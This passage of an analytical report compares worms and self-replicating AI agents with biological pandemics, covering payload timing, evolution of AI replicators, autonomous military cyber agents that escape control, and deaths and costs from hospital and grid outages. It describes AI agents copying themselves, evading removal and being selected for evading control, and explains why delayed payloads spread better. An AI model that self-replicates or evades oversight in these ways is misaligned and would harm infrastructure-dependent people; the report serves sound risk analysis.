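Delaying the payload does not hide the spread. The researchers who monitored unused internet addresses would have noticed Code Red and Slammer just as quickly if neither had done any harm. A worm can scan more slowly to attract less attention, but then it needs a longer delay before the payload runs. An AI worm also has to run a large model on other people's GPUs, and the owners may notice.

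### The trade-off between severity and spread

A pathogen has to multiply inside its host to spread. According to the trade-off hypothesis, multiplying faster makes the host more contagious but also does more damage, and a host that dies or stays in bed infects fewer people. This hypothesis largely replaced biologists' older view that pathogens inevitably become milder because a dead host can't infect anyone. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* reports that experiments never confirmed a universal trend toward milder pathogens.

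*Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* expresses this by adding a death rate to the formula for R0. Let δ be the rate at which the infection kills its hosts. The infection rate β and the recovery rate μ both depend on it:

R0 = β(δ) / (δ + μ(δ))

Suppose that hosts recover at a rate of 0.1 per day and that the transmission rate is β = δ / (δ + 0.05), where δ is the death rate from infection. Transmission then rises steeply with δ at first and levels off later. A mild strain with δ = 0.01 has an R0 of 1.5. R0 rises to 3.4 at δ = 0.07 but falls back to 1.5 at δ = 0.5, because hosts die too soon to infect many others. Selection would favor the middle strain of these three. The hypothesis therefore predicts an intermediate level of harm, but that level can still be severe, since the middle strain in this example kills about 40 percent of the people it infects.

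The result depends on the shape of the curve. If β rose ever more steeply with δ, selection would favor the deadliest strain. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* notes that models usually assume a curve that levels off, though few studies have tested this. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* points out that if the rates could change independently, a virus could become both milder and more contagious. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) reviewed the field in *The adaptive evolution of virulence* and found some successes but an overall poor connection between theory and data.

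Selection for mildness is probably weak in COVID-19. Patients who die usually do so more than two weeks after their first symptoms, after they have already infected nearly everyone they will infect.

### The Witty worm

Software has a similar trade-off, because a worm that wipes its host's disk can no longer spread from that machine. The Witty worm of March 2004 damaged disks as it spread. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) calls it the first widespread internet worm with a destructive payload. It entered computers through a flaw in firewall programs made by Internet Security Systems, one day after the flaw became public. It infected at most 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes.

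Each copy of the worm sent itself to 20,000 random addresses, overwrote 65 kilobytes at a random place on the disk and started again. eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* quoted an analysis contrasting this slow corruption with a command that erases the whole disk at once.

The worm could spread only because it corrupted disks slowly. Only about one internet address in 360,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. If each copy had wiped its machine's disk after sending 20,000 packets, it would have infected 0.06 other machines on average, and the worm would have died out. Each copy of the real worm took 56 seconds to send that many packets, at an average of 357 per second, and so destroyed only about 4 megabytes an hour.

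The Witty worm crashed its hosts, but it had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines first. Half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to the worm's payload. By then, a copy could have sent enough packets to infect 43 other machines if any vulnerable machines had still been uninfected.

A delayed payload avoids the trade-off completely if it runs after the spreading is over. Until then δ is zero, so a worm that will wipe every disk on Friday spreads as well before Friday as one with no payload. NotPetya used a short delay, usually waiting between ten minutes and an hour before restarting an infected machine and locking its disk, which gave it time to spread through the company's network.

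The delay fails if defenders find and remove the program before the date. It can also fail if the payload destroys something the worm still needs. An AI worm that wiped each machine a week after infecting it would soon lose the GPUs its newer copies relied on. Wiping all machines on one date would avoid this.

Natural selection could not maintain a strain that destroys all its hosts at once, because it would leave no descendants. A person can still write a worm that does this, since its author may not care whether the worm survives.

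### Mutation, disguise and reasoning

A pathogen can also get past defenses by changing. Influenza viruses make many errors when they copy their genes, and they don't correct those errors. Some errors alter the surface proteins that antibodies recognize, so people can catch influenza again within a few years. For the same reason, the World Health Organization revises its vaccine recommendations twice a year. SARS-CoV-2, the COVID-19 virus, corrects some of its errors, but its lineages still gained about two lasting changes a month. The Omicron variant, identified in November 2021, had more than 30 changes in the protein that most vaccines target, and it infected many people who had been immune to earlier variants.

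Computers check copied files for errors and normally resend any damaged parts, so a worm's copies are usually identical. When an error gets through, it usually breaks the program. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) reports that ordinary machine code tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of its contents, but estimates that complex new functions evolve best when 10 to 40 percent of changes are harmless.

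A few chance errors have helped malicious programs. One corrupted version of the CIH virus still spread, and most antivirus scanners missed it. A bug in Microsoft Word produced thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are small programs hidden in documents. A variant could survive as long as its copying command was intact.

Many computer viruses are designed to disguise themselves, for example by encrypting their code with a new key in each copy. Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that the disguise changes a program's appearance but not its behavior, so a defense that recognizes the behavior stops every copy. They conclude that natural selection has nothing to act on. This goes slightly too far, because some disguises may fool a scanner better than others. But each copy gets a new disguise, so it doesn't inherit one that worked.

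An AI agent can change its behavior without any copying error. If one password fails, it can try another or look for a different flaw, as the University of Toronto's experimental worm did. A virus population gets past a new obstacle only if some copies already differ in the right way, whereas a single agent might get past it on the second attempt.

### What natural selection requires

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. Individuals must vary, the variations must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit those variations. Biological viruses meet all three. Boudry and Friederich classify most computer viruses as a marginal case because nothing makes their copies vary.

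| Replicator | Source of variation | Inherited? | Differing success? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influenza virus | Copying errors | Yes | Yes |
| Slammer | None | Exact copies | Only by chance or connection speed |
| Virus that disguises itself | New appearance in each copy | No | Slight |
| Text-borne infection | Agents reword the text | Partly | Yes |
| AI agent that leaves notes for its copies | Agents revise the notes | Yes | Likely |

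Programs can evolve if their language tolerates errors. *The artificial life lesson* describes Tierra, a simulated world from 1990 that began with one self-copying program of 80 instructions. Its designer chose a language in which programs could usually still run after random changes. Within hours, descendants had shrunk to 45 instructions. Parasites then appeared that had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbor's, and later some hosts evolved resistance to them.

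AI model weights are also less fragile than machine code, since a model usually still works after compression. But ordinary copying doesn't alter the weights, so most variation among self-replicating agents would come from retraining or from notes like those that helped later copies in the Anthropic experiment.

Malicious software as a whole has changed a great deal. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares its history to one community of plants and animals replacing another as conditions change. But people wrote nearly all the new versions. Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that malicious programs could evolve quickly on their own, because computer viruses reproduce so fast. They cited an experiment in which bacteria became able to feed on a new substance after about 31,500 generations, and thought malicious programs could go through that many generations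 within weeks.

That would require a new generation about every minute. In Palisade's demonstration, an AI agent took about 54 minutes per copy, and at that rate 31,500 generations would take more than three years. Simpler adaptations need far fewer generations, but self-replicating agents would probably change much faster through reasoning than through random variation.

### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

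Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will shape AI systems even if none escapes human control. Companies and armies will adapt AI agents to many tasks, keep and copy the most successful, and drop the others. An agent that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes perform better. Competition will also push people to supervise agents less. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for traits that expand an AI system's influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the system intends any harm.

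Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses natural selection in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also cover animal breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs docile by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Selection usually produces selfishness only when it is blind, and people still decide which AI systems to copy. They don't claim that this makes AI safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could breed aggressive AI in the same way. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves without human supervision could evolve in dangerous ways.

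The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this reassurance is too strong. In *Evolvable AI*, they make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. But farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or wool, which did not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control favors the systems that evade it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

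In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. Boudry expects some AI systems to eventually copy themselves in the wild, but compares the likely result to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe. That history is weak evidence about replicators that evolve because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves wrote, most computer viruses don't vary.

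Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that tests of an AI system's behavior can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves. Those experiments are good evidence of copying but not of evolution, since Palisade's chains of copies lasted only a few generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose measuring how close a system is to being able to evolve, which would make the dispute easier to settle.

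Even if digital replicators evolved in the wild, selection would favor the ones that spread and survive, which need not be the most destructive. A copy that lost its disk-wiping payload would stay on its host longer and attract less attention. Evolved replicators might still do harm by taking computing power that people need. Iliopoulos and colleagues warned that evolving malware could be disastrous, but they also thought it entirely possible that most evolved forms would be harmless.

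## How a software outbreak could kill people

Software can kill people only through things they depend on, so the number of deaths depends on what the infected machines do, how long they stay down and how well people manage without them. A worm that stopped a few hundred machines in hospitals might kill several people, while one that stopped most of the office computers in a country might kill none.

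### Hospitals

The best evidence comes from hospitals, which treat very sick people, rely on computers and record deaths. Attacks on hospitals are common. In October 2026 a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico Health System to send ambulances elsewhere and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026).

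WannaCry infected 34 hospital trusts, the organizations that run hospitals in England's National Health Service. They lost access to records and devices such as MRI scanners, and five diverted ambulances. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared infected trusts with the others, using daily records from April to June 2017. In the week of the attack, infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients than expected and had 6 percent fewer emergency department visits. They also canceled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than usual. The researchers found no increase in deaths.

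The study offers limited reassurance because it counted only deaths in emergency departments, of which all of England had 310 that week. It left out any patients who died on a ward, or months later because of a delayed diagnosis. At least 139 of the canceled appointments were for patients with possible cancer. The margin of error also allows for up to 0.1 additional deaths per infected trust per day, or about two dozen across all infected trusts over the week.

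*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, which studied a different question, found that English hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017 than other hospitals. If 100 is the average, as is usual for such indexes, a week's disruption can't explain the difference, because deaths in that week would have had to more than quadruple. Hospitals that had not updated their computers probably differed from the others in other ways too.

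American data show more harm. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 ransomware attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The researchers used records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance program, mainly for people aged 65 and over. They focused on patients already in the hospital when an attack began, because the attack couldn't have affected who was admitted.

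Such patients tend to be sicker than those who have just gone home, so the researchers measured the same gap at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. Compared with those hospitals, the attacks raised the in-hospital death rate by 0.77 percentage points, or 21 percent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time. When the researchers used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.2 percentage points, or 36 percent. The version published in 2026 reports an increase of 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

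The increase was larger, between 36 and 55 percent, in the 31 attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the attacks caused the deaths. However, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may have had only weeks to live anyway.

The same researchers estimate a total of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years (quoted in *The State of Ransomware in the U.S*, Dissent, 2024). About 4 percent of US hospitals were attacked in that period. If every US hospital had been attacked once, the same rate would give roughly 1,000 to 1,700 Medicare deaths. Tripling this to allow for other patients and scaling it to the world's population gives about 75,000 to 120,000 deaths from one attack on every hospital in the world, less than 1 percent of COVID-19's toll.

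This estimate could be much too low, because nearby hospitals took in nearly all the patients that the attacked ones turned away. If every hospital failed at once, those patients would have nowhere to go. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighboring hospitals, but a single attack can strain them. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) cites an attack on four facilities that increased emergency visits at nearby hospitals by 15 percent.

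*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of published studies and social media posts, reports that the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40 to 4.5 percent at hospitals near one that had been attacked. The number of patients was probably small, since one such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5 percent.

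It is hard to prove that a cyberattack killed a particular person. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals, and disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. A patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital trust later named a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. Claims Journal (2025) called this the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death.

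Two earlier cases are less clear. In 2019 ransomware locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit claiming that the outage caused staff to miss signs of distress in a baby's heartbeat during labor. The baby suffered brain damage and died nine months later. SecureWorld (2024) reported that the hospital denied responsibility and settled out of court. In 2020 a woman died after an attack on the university hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to drive to another city. German prosecutors dropped the case because they could not show that the delay had killed her.

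### Power failures

A power failure affects hospitals and nearly everything else people depend on. Power failures, whatever their cause, are the best guide to what a digital pandemic could do. People die when home ventilators and oxygen machines stop, when generators fill a room with carbon monoxide and when candles start fires. Traffic lights go dark, ambulances take longer to arrive, and homes become too hot or too cold.

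The blackout of August 14 and 15, 2003, cut power to New York City in summer heat. Anderson and Bell (2012) found about 90 more deaths during the blackout than expected from the weather, the season and long-term trends. Fatal accidents more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by 25 percent. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* puts the overall increase at 28 percent and lists possible reasons, including closed pharmacies and stopped elevators, which forced frail people to climb stairs.

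The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, was less deadly for its size. It affected more than 50 million people for about ten hours, in mild weather. According to *Blackout in Spain*, the grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day, and a government report later found a technical cause. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300, and no detectable excess in Portugal. They give the Spanish increase as 2.4 percent, which looks like an error, because Spain has about 1,160 deaths a day at that time of year and 167 more over three days is nearly 5 percent.

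Even these deaths are uncertain. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and found 147 excess deaths over three days, or 4.2 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero. Eleven of the 161 other three-day spring periods they examined, drawn from six years, had higher totals. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in Spain over the full week. They suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

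Cold makes an outage more dangerous. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of people in Texas without power, some for days. State officials counted 246 deaths, most from exposure to cold, and BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 excess deaths. Some people would have died in the storm even with the power on. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* partly accounts for this by comparing Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it. Residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die within seven days and about 10 percent more likely to die within 30 days.

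None of these outages lasted long enough to show what happens when help and supplies run out. A closer example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and destroyed the island's grid. *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* reports that residents went without power for an average of 84 days. After a month, only 9 of 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Flooding also interrupted water and sanitation for about half the population.

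The government at first counted 64 deaths. Later estimates were far higher, but they disagree:

- Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 1,650 more deaths in about six months than in the same months a year earlier. The death rate rose by 13 percent.
- Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September to February. That is an increase of about 20 percent.
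- Scientific American's *Hurricane Maria Contributed to Nearly 5,000 Deaths, Researchers Say* describes a household survey that gave 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December. The survey's margin of error ran from about 800 to 8,500.

Many people left the island after the storm, so fewer deaths than before would have been expected among those who stayed. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found only 1,191 excess deaths when they ignored this migration. Their figure of 2,975, which accounts for migration and changes in the population's age, is the best of the three estimates. Cowan and colleagues made a cruder comparison with a single earlier year.

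Some of these people died because of wind, floods or blocked roads, so the figures overstate the deaths caused by the outage alone. But Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and medical supplies from the mainland, and many of its residents could leave. In a worldwide outage, there would be no unaffected region to send supplies or take people in.

### Water, transport, medical devices and supplies

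Water systems need electricity to pump water and working controls to treat it, so a worm that disabled them could cause disease as well as thirst. In 1993 a parasite got through a treatment plant in Milwaukee, making about 400,000 people ill and killing more than 50, most of whom had AIDS. Hackers have already reached some water systems. In January 2024 they made a tank overflow in the small Texas town of Muleshoe, and the operators took over by hand. A worm that stopped treatment in many cities could make millions ill, but people who knew their water was untreated could boil it if they had fuel.

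Transport usually fails safely, by stopping. The faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 grounded thousands of flights but caused no plane crashes. Stopping road traffic even saves some lives, because road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. A program that takes control of moving vehicles is a greater danger. In 2015 two researchers disabled a Jeep's transmission over the internet while it was on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Suppose a worm infected 10 million cars, one in twenty was moving when the payload ran, and one in a hundred of those had a crash that killed one person. About 5,000 people would die.

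Software can harm people with implanted medical devices almost as directly as a pathogen can. In 2017 US regulators announced a security update for 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker with radio equipment could have changed their settings or drained their batteries. The attacker had to be close to the patient, so a worm could hardly have exploited the flaw. Even if all these pacemakers had failed and every patient had died, the death toll would have been about 3 percent of COVID-19's.

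A failure in the supply of medicine could kill far more people. In February 2024 ransomware hit Change Healthcare, which processes prescriptions and insurance claims in the United States, and many pharmacies had trouble filling prescriptions. Most people can survive for a while without their medicine, but roughly 9 million people worldwide have type 1 diabetes and would die within days or weeks without insulin. Roughly 3 million are on dialysis, and most of them would die within a few weeks without it. If a digital pandemic cut off both treatments everywhere for two months, about 12 million people could die, not far below COVID-19's toll.

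Puerto Rico's experience suggests that losing both treatments completely is unlikely. Dialysis centers there ran short of fuel, clean water and working telephones, and some brought in supplies and generators from the mainland. In the six months after the storm, death rates rose by 17 percent for kidney failure and 15 percent for diabetes, according to Cowan and colleagues. These increases are serious, but most patients evidently still got enough treatment to survive. A computer failure would also leave insulin factories, trucks and dialysis machines physically intact, though it could cut off their electricity.

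### How long an outage would have to last

About 58 million people die worldwide in an ordinary year. COVID-19's 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 therefore raised mortality by:

14.8 million / (2 × 58 million) = 0.13, or 13 percent

Cowan and colleagues found the same increase in Puerto Rico. To match COVID-19, a digital pandemic would have to put the whole world in roughly the condition of Puerto Rico after Maria and keep it there for two years. Puerto Ricans were without power for an average of 84 days out of about 200. At that rate, the average person would spend about five months of each year without electricity.

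The same calculation works for other outages. COVID-19's toll equals about 93 days of ordinary deaths worldwide. Dividing 93 days by the increase in mortality gives the time needed to match it:

| Event | Increase in deaths | Measured over | Time to match COVID-19 if the whole world had the same increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain, 2025 | 4–5% | 3 days | 5 to 6 years |
| Tokyo after a typhoon, 2019 | 11% | 3 days | 2 years 4 months |
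| Puerto Rico, Cowan and colleagues | 13% | 6 months | 2 years |
| Puerto Rico, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues | about 20% | 6 months | 1 year 3 months |
| New York, 2003 | 28% | 2 days | 11 months |

The Tokyo figure comes from a study that Konstantinoudis and Riou cite. The rows based on two or three days are poor guides to a long outage. Mortality might fall as people found generators and moved in with relatives, or because the frailest had already died. It might also rise as fuel, medicine and clean water ran out. In Puerto Rico, the risk stayed high among older men and in the poorest municipalities throughout the six months studied.

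A two-day outage like New York's would cause about 90,000 deaths if it covered the whole world, which is well under 1 percent of COVID-19's toll. To match that toll, an outage that affected only one person in eight would have to double deaths among those people for two years.

### Cyberattacks on power grids

No known cyberattack has caused an outage close to this length. In December 2015 Russian hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. A year later a more automated attack cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. In January 2024 a cyberattack in Lviv shut off the heating in more than 600 apartment buildings for almost two days, in freezing weather. At the end of 2025 hackers damaged control equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar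 farms, but the power stayed on. No public report links a death to any of these attacks.

Russia's bombing of Ukraine's grid had a much greater effect than its cyberattacks. A missile can destroy a transformer that takes a year or more to replace, while most cyberattacks leave the equipment working once operators regain control. In a 2007 test, however, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by repeatedly connecting it to the grid out of sync. If a worm could do this to many large machines at once, recovery would depend on how fast factories could build replacements.

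### The argument over mass death

A worldwide outage of a year or two would require physical damage on a huge scale or an attacker that defenders could not remove. Dubber and Lazar (2025) made the case for the second possibility in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They defined a military AI cyber agent as an AI system that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human control. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but argued that AI tools could already handle nearly every step of an attack and were weakest at the last, deciding independently how to achieve the mission's goal.

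Their argument has two parts. First, governments that want to threaten an enemy will aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because the possibility of mass civilian deaths makes the threat effective. A small country might also build an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership. Governments that fear falling behind may release such systems before testing them properly. Second, an agent that escaped control could copy itself around the world, divide its model among many machines and replace any parts that defenders removed. Defenders could never be sure they had found every copy, and removing the agent completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

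This case is stronger than past worms would suggest, because it includes a way for an outage to keep coming back. Operators who restored power by hand could lose it again whenever they reconnected their computers. But Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how many people would die. They define a catastrophe as an event with enormous losses and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. The tsunami killed about 230,000 people, less than 2 percent of COVID-19's death toll. An attack could therefore meet their definition and still kill far fewer people than these pandemics did.

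They also answer three objections:

- Critics might say that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that network traffic follows fixed rules and is easier to interpret than the physical world, and that WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world without any ability to adapt.
- An agent might be too large to copy itself unnoticed. They cite several thefts in which hackers moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone detected them.
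- Governments might ban such agents. A ban would be hard to verify, they say, and software leaks much more easily than nuclear material.

These replies are mostly about whether such an agent could exist and survive, rather than whether it could keep the power off. A copy on a rented server is hard to find, but it does no harm to a grid that operators have disconnected from the internet and are running by hand. Dubber and Lazar themselves recommend manual controls and separated networks. The more worrying part of their case is their warning that many existing systems lack them.

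Others have predicted far more deaths. In 2008 William Graham, who led a US commission on electromagnetic attacks, told Congress that losing 90 percent of the American population was "in the correct range" if such an attack destroyed the country's infrastructure. In an electromagnetic attack, the attacker sets off a nuclear weapon high above a country to burn out its electronics. Graham reasoned that a rural economy without modern infrastructure could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time. Writers on cyberattacks have since borrowed the 90 percent figure.

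This was a guess about how many people the land could feed, not a model of the first year. It depends on almost nothing being repaired and almost no help arriving from abroad. The weapon Graham described would also destroy equipment, which a cyberattack usually does not. If 90 percent of Americans died, the toll would be about 20 times that of COVID-19 worldwide, but neither the claim nor the reasoning behind it shows how software could cause those deaths.

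In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, argued that such predictions of sudden collapse reflect a long-standing anxiety about depending on technology, and that historical evidence contradicts them. People in disasters rarely panic and usually help one another. The bombing of cities in the Second World War killed huge numbers of people but did not cause the social collapse that air-power theorists had predicted. Blackouts and hurricanes have disrupted modern cities without destroying them.

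Puerto Rico's experience supports Lawson's view. The island lost nearly all of its electricity for weeks and much of it for months, but its death rate rose by only 13 to 20 percent, far below Graham's estimate. Hospitals ran generators, neighbors shared food, and people moved to where they could get treatment. A forecast that multiplies the number of people without power by a fixed chance of death omits these responses.

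But most of Lawson's examples are local disasters, or wars in which the government kept working. People adapted partly by using resources from places the disaster had not reached, and a digital pandemic might leave few such places. The 1991 Gulf War is a counterexample. Bombing destroyed most of Iraq's power supply, which stopped water pumps and sewage treatment, and disease spread. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated that about 111,000 civilians died from the war's effects on health. That was roughly 0.6 percent of Iraq's population, three times the share of the world's population that COVID-19 killed.

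The Iraqi estimate is uncertain, and the country also suffered from sanctions, uprisings and mass displacement. Still, it makes a death toll on the scale of COVID-19 plausible if an outage is severe enough and outside help is limited. But Iraq's power plants were in ruins, and sanctions made spare parts hard to get. To cause a similar outage, software would have to break equipment on a similar scale or keep shutting it down faster than people could restart it.

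## Economic damage from worms and from pandemics

English hospital data are consistent with at most about two dozen deaths from WannaCry, while COVID-19 killed more than 600,000 times as many people worldwide. The economic gap is much narrower. WannaCry cost about a billion dollars, and COVID-19 cost the world roughly 14,000 times that in lost output. But cost estimates are even less reliable than death tolls, and estimates for the same event can differ severalfold depending on what they include.

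### Lost output from COVID-19

Economists usually measure a pandemic's cost by comparing gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, with what forecasters had expected before the outbreak:

lost output = sum over the years of (forecast GDP − actual GDP)

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) repeatedly lowered its estimate of the economic loss from COVID-19. In the autumn of 2020, its chief economist expected a loss of about $28 trillion by 2025, according to City AM. By January 2021, the estimate was $22 trillion (Malay Mail, 2021). *Swift action prevented Covid-induced recession from being three times worse, IMF says* (Derhally, 2021) reported $15 trillion for 2020 to 2024. The later estimates cover one year less, but most of the drop came from a faster recovery than the IMF had expected.

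This report uses a figure of $13.8 trillion for the global output lost to COVID-19 by 2024, from *Global output loss from COVID-19 to hit $13.8 tln by 2024* (Moneim, 2022). That is about 15 percent of what the world produced in a year at the time. The IMF published the figure around the same time as *A Global Strategy to Manage the Long-Term Risks of COVID-19* (Agarwal, Farrar and colleagues, 2022), a working paper on living with the virus.

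The head of the IMF later gave much smaller figures of $3.7 trillion in October 2023, according to Quartz, and $3.3 trillion in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Both were described as losses since 2020, but they are probably one year's shortfall rather than a running total. The $3.3 trillion figure is about 3 percent of one year's world output, and the IMF's *Slow-Healing Scars* (2021) had predicted a shortfall of about 3 percent for 2024 alone.

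Actual world GDP supports the larger figure. Yicai Global compared it with the IMF's October 2019 forecast and found it 6 percent lower in 2020 and 3.5 percent lower in 2021. By 2023 the yearly gaps added up to more than 17 percent of a year's output, and the IMF expected another 4.6 percent in 2024. The total is about 22 percent, or roughly $20 trillion. Some of that is due to the war in Ukraine and the rise in interest rates, which the 2019 forecast did not include.

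Even a perfect figure for lost output would combine the effects of the virus with those of the response to it. Lockdowns caused part of the loss but also saved lives. Government spending reduced the loss but left debts that the figure would not include.

### The value placed on lives

The best-known estimate for the United States is larger than the IMF's for the whole world. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, added health losses to lost output:

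| Part of the US cost | Trillions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Lost output over ten years | 7.6 |
| Early deaths | 4.4 |
| Long-term illness | 2.6 |
| Mental health | 1.6 |
| Total | 16.1 |

Cutler and Summers explain in an appendix that the lost output is the gap between two official forecasts for 2020 to 2030, one from before the pandemic and one from July 2020. The other three rows, just over half the total, are monetary values assigned to health losses.

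Economists value a death by what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Cutler and Summers applied that value to about 625,000 expected deaths, for a total of $4.4 trillion. At $10 million per life, a value common in US environmental and health policy, the same deaths would cost $6.3 trillion. Cutler and Summers also counted the mental health harm to 80 million additional people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, at $20,000 each for one year.

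They assumed that the United States would largely contain the virus by the autumn of 2021, but COVID-19 had killed a million Americans by May 2022. IFP's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) redid the calculation with later data and again got about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. The components of the total had changed significantly, so the match between the two totals is partly luck.

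Other methods give very different values for the same deaths. Viscusi (2023), in *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, valued deaths worldwide at $29.4 trillion, including $12.7 trillion for the United States. Silva, Goosby and Reid (2023), in *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America*, put the loss from a million American deaths at $3.57 trillion, less than a third of Viscusi's US figure.

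Viscusi's total also depends heavily on where people died. Americans made up 17 percent of the deaths but 43 percent of the cost, so one American death is weighted the same as 3.7 deaths elsewhere. The difference arises because people in richer countries can pay more to avoid a risk, not because their deaths are a greater loss.

Adding the value of lives to lost output also counts some losses twice. When a worker dies, the lost earnings reduce GDP, but the value of the life already reflects the worker's wish to keep earning. The overlap is fairly small for COVID-19, because most of its victims were past working age. It may be larger for mental health, where some of the distress came from losing a job in the recession. Nobody has priced deaths from worms in this way, so the fairest comparison uses lost output alone.

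### The 1918 influenza and the Black Death

In *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020), the economists Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimated that the 1918 influenza killed 2.1 percent of the world's population and reduced GDP by 6 percent in a typical country. The First World War makes the influenza's economic effect hard to measure, so they separated the effects of the two by comparing countries with different death rates from influenza and from the war.

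The United States lost only about 0.5 percent of its population, so the same proportion would mean a fall in GDP of about 1.5 percent. François Velde of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago likewise found that the American recession was short and mild.

World output in 2020 was also 6 percent below its expected level, although COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of people than the 1918 influenza did. Deaths alone can't explain the economic damage. In 2020 governments closed businesses and borders for months, and many people could stay home because they worked on computers. In 1918 most closures lasted weeks, and most people had to keep going to work.

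The Black Death killed close to half of England's population but eventually left laborers better off. Landowners had to compete for workers, and in 1351 Parliament tried to cap wages. Prices rose too, and most laborers gained little for a generation, but by the mid-1400s their wages bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. If half the population dies and output per survivor rises by a third, total output still falls by a third.

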